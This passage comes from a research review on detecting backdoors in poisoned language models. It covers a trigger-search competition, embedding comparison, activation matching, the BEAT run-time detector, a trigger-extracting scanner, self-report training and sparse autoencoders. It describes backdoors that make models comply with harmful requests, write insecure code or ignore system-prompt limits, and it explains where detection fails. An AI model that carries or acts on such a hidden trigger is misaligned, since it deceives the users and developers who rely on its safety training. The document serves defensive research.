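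$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} r_\phi\big(x,\pi_j(x+t_j)\big),$$

and the lowest score won. The suffixes could not contain instructions or make a model repeat the same harmful text every time.

| Suffix | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| First place (TML) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
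| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Third place (Cod) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| No suffix | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

The winning team covered 91% of the distance between no suffix and the true triggers, and the second team covered 84%. Five of the twelve teams covered less than a quarter. Mitka found the trigger for model 4 exactly and the one for model 5 except for its last character. TML's suffixes for models 2, 3 and 5 contained pieces of the true triggers. No team came close to the trigger for model 1.

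TML's suffix for model 4 shared no tokens with the true trigger but produced more harmful responses than the trigger did. The organisers call this the only case in which a team beat the true trigger, but their leaderboard shows that the fifth-placed team also beat it on the same model, with a score of −6.0.

Such results would not prove to a defender that someone had poisoned a model, because some suffixes can also break the safety training of a model that has no backdoor. Even random suffixes lowered the average score of model 1 from 2.8 to −0.5 in the organisers' tests. The teams did not have this problem, since they knew that all five models had backdoors.

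### What helped the best teams

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token suffixes. The top two teams narrowed the search by looking at the numbers that the embedding layer assigns to each token. They assumed that poisoned training changes these numbers most for the tokens in the trigger.

TML compared the numbers representing each token between every pair of models. For each model, it kept only the tokens that were among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons with the others. This left 33 to 62 candidates for models 2 to 5 and 480 for model 1. Even 62 candidates give only about 900 million five-token suffixes, few enough for a random search that keeps any change lowering the reward. Mitka used a similar comparison and guessed the English words missing from the fifth trigger. The organisers had told the teams that some triggers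 were readable and that none contained spaces.

The comparison works because the five models shared a base model and most of their training data but had different triggers. Ordinary training probably changed the embeddings in much the same way in all five, so the remaining differences pointed to the triggers. A defender with one model could compare it with the public base model instead, but the differences would then reflect both ordinary training and the poison. Rando and colleagues think a real defender is unlikely to have such a set of models, and they call for methods that work without one.

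Cod's result is a better guide to what that defender could achieve. The team repeatedly altered and combined its best suffixes to make harmful responses more likely, without comparing embeddings. This method worked well on four models and failed on the fifth. But Cod also had help from knowing what the backdoor did and that the trigger came at the end of the prompt, from a clean reward model to rank its suffixes, and from examples of harmful responses taken from another poisoned model.

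The high poisoning rate may also have made the triggers easier to find. It was five times the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's attack had started to work, and the competition included no weaker backdoors for comparison.

### An implied reward as a test

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, used the same five models to test another signal. As in the derivation of DPO, the log-ratio between a model and its reference can serve as an implied reward. For a safe response $y^+$ and a harmful one $y^-$, the gap between their implied rewards is

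$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

A negative gap means training has favoured the harmful response over the safe one. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a suffix, about 40% with the triggers of the other four models, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Xie and colleagues generated the harmful responses by giving each model its true trigger, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those responses with the trigger still in place. A high probability is therefore unsurprising. A defender looking for an unknown trigger would have neither the trigger nor the responses.

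The gap could still guide a search. Xie and colleagues used a version of it to look for suffixes that defeat the safety training of ordinary chat models. A single attempt succeeded on 49% of test requests for Vicuna 7B but only 4.8% for the chat version of Llama 2. Such a search can therefore find working suffixes in models without a planted backdoor.

### Comparing one suspect model with a clean one

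A more recent method needs only one suspect model and one clean public model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because the trigger does not appear in those prompts. If $h_\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer $\ell$, each new prompt gets the score

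$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\big(1-\cos(h_\ell(x),h'_\ell(x))\big).$$

A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy has not learned.

The tests included models 3 and 5 from the competition. Haselhorst and colleagues say these were poisoned through DPO, although the organisers report using RLHF. Prompts with the true trigger scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while similar prompts that should not activate the backdoor scored 8 and 6 above.

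The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts on many subjects to see what a defender without the trigger would find. Groups related to the backdoor ranked much higher than expected by chance, especially those containing harmful requests. A defender could learn from this that the model handles harmful requests strangely, but not which string activates the backdoor. Even the conclusion about harmful requests is uncertain, because the clean model had received different safety training and would refuse differently anyway.

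### Catching the trigger in use

A defender can wait for the attacker to use the trigger instead of searching for it. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a run-time test called BEAT, which needs only the model's text output. BEAT uses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. It adds each incoming prompt to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. A prompt with the trigger tends to remove the refusal, while other prompts, even harmful ones, leave it mostly intact. To measure the change, BEAT samples ten short openings of the response to the probe alone and ten to the combination, then calculates the distance between the two sets.

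BEAT's average AUROC was 99.6% on the five competition models and 99.6–99.7% on SFT backdoors in Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of untriggered prompts, BEAT caught every triggered prompt for both kinds of backdoor.

This is some of the best evidence that one defence can work on both SFT and RLHF backdoors, though all of these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. ONION, an older method that looks for words that make a prompt less natural, was far less consistent. On one set of prompts, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, it caught every use of a trigger made of digits and punctuation but only 9% of uses of a readable English one.

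A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a public service. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, about 500 of every 501 alarms would be false.

BEAT also depends on the model's refusals. *From Poisoned to Aware* tested it on five SFT backdoors. BEAT caught all triggered prompts for a standard compliance backdoor, 90% for one that produced gibberish, and at most 1.5% for the other three. Two of those three made the model write insecure code or ignore the limits in its system prompt, so a test based on refusing harmful requests may miss them. BEAT's failure on the third is harder to explain, because that backdoor did make the model comply with harmful requests, though the attacker had planted it with harmless questions and answers.

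The activation probes that Hubinger's team used on its sleeper agents in 2024 also work while the model is in use, but they require access to its activations. They are linear probes, simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of the activations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even when Anthropic trained them on general pairs of contrasting examples that contained no information about the trigger. However, they can detect the backdoor only once the trigger appears in a prompt. The backdoors came from SFT, so the result does not show whether a backdoor planted through preferences would be as easy to detect.

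### Extracting the trigger from what the model remembers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that can reconstruct a trigger from a single model. The scanner exploits the fact that language models tend to memorise training data, including poisoned examples. When given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, a poisoned model often writes out whole training examples, including the trigger.

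The scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks the strings by three effects on the model. A real trigger tends to receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and make the model's usual response less likely. Finally, it tries the ten best candidates on a set of prompts to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

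The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, and five of six that write insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the scanner failed, it had either not isolated the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it too low.

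An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time, and in one of the code models the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one. Mitka's nearly complete trigger for the fifth competition model was similarly effective. But approximate triggers work less well if training has narrowed the range of inputs that activate the backdoor, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

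Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim. This is true of the search but not of the last step, which uses one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests would need a third test.

All 47 poisoned models had SFT backdoors. Preference training may leave less to extract because in PPO, for example, the model generates its own responses and gets no reward for reproducing a poisoned training example. The five competition models would be a good way to test this.

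### Training a model to report its trigger

The self-report method in *From Poisoned to Aware* scores a model's guess at its own trigger by adding the guess to ten prompts and measuring the share $R_{\text{ASR}}$ of responses that show the planted behaviour. A second score, $R_{\text{length}}$, favours short triggers, and the total reward is

$$R=\tfrac12 R_{\text{ASR}}\,(1+R_{\text{length}}).$$

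A short guess that does not work therefore earns nothing. Good guesses are rare at first, so the method stores and reuses them. In one run without this storage, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but still did not learn to report it.

The researchers then used the reported triggers to retrain the models to behave normally. The table compares the resulting attack success rates with those after BEEAR and after retraining on triggers found by GCG, a gradient-based search for effective suffixes.

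| SFT backdoor | No defence | BEEAR | Triggers from GCG | Self-reported triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.4% | 18.2% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
| Same aim, planted with harmless examples | 67.3% | 42.0% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Ignores limits in the system prompt | 85.4% | 0.5% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Produces gibberish | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 48.2% | 36.4% | 0% |

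Self-reported triggers gave consistently low rates. BEEAR was slightly better against two of the backdoors, but it also cut the gibberish model's score on a general-knowledge test from 39.7% to 11.9%.

However, the defender has to know what the backdoor does to score the guesses. The model also has to be trained with SFT on reversed copies of the original training data, so that it learns to produce the prompt from the response. Without this step, the reinforcement learning that follows did not work well. The method therefore suits a developer who still has the poisoned dataset rather than someone who has only downloaded the model. The tests did not include a backdoor planted through preference training.

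### Searching with sparse autoencoders

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder on a model with 360 million parameters, poisoned to write insecure database queries when the prompt contains a particular year. One autoencoder, a crosscoder, learned from the activations of the original and poisoned models side by side, while the other learned from the difference between the two sets of activations.

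At the main layer tested, the best feature of the difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the crosscoder's best feature scored at most 0.01. The score combines precision and recall, with a penalty for false alarms. The difference-based autoencoder's best feature responded to a quarter of the triggered inputs and to no untriggered ones.

That modest recall comes from the test itself. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs, and 20% of the inputs contained the trigger, so no feature could catch more than a quarter. With perfect precision, the maximum score is

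$$\frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40.$$

The difference-based method therefore did as well as the test allowed. But Kumar used labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a defender would not have, to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. The method also needs the original model, and the attack poisoned 40% of the SFT data, an unusually large share.

A feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Many features in the models' attention and other processing layers responded reliably to the trigger, but disabling them rarely stopped the switch. Disabling features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to, could stop it. For backdoors planted through preference training, the closest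 evidence is a method that used sparse features to repair a poisoned reward model but needed the real trigger to do so.

### Triggers that are not fixed strings

Most of these searches work less well when the trigger is a writing style, a sentence structure or a topic. Microsoft's scanner looks for strings that recur in leaked text, but a style can be worded differently in every poisoned example. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poisoned examples when they looked for leaked training data in a model with a trigger based on meaning. Comparing embeddings would have a similar problem, because a trigger made of common words need not change any one token's embedding much. The self-report method tests a guess by adding it to a prompt, which works for a phrase but not for a sentence structure.

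BEAT depends less on the exact words, but it still adds the suspicious prompt to another text, which can disturb a trigger based on structure. Its AUROC fell to 93.7% for an SFT backdoor with such a trigger but rose to 96.5% with three probes. The three older detectors in the same test reached at most 75.8%.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how a defender who already knows the bad behaviour might find a trigger based on meaning. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret those changes. The method recovered the triggers of simple experimental backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

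Activation matching has the opposite weakness. It could not locate the triggers of the two competition models because these were arbitrary strings, and the method relies on prompts related in meaning to the trigger. For example, one of Haselhorst and colleagues' SFT backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a particular series of novels. Ordinary prompts about the series scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing enthusiasm for other fiction scored 2.7, so a defender could work out the trigger from them.

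All five competition models had fixed strings as triggers, so the results don't show how well a defender could find a trigger that is based on meaning and planted through preference training. Fu and colleagues' DPO experiment, which used years as triggers, showed that such backdoors are possible.
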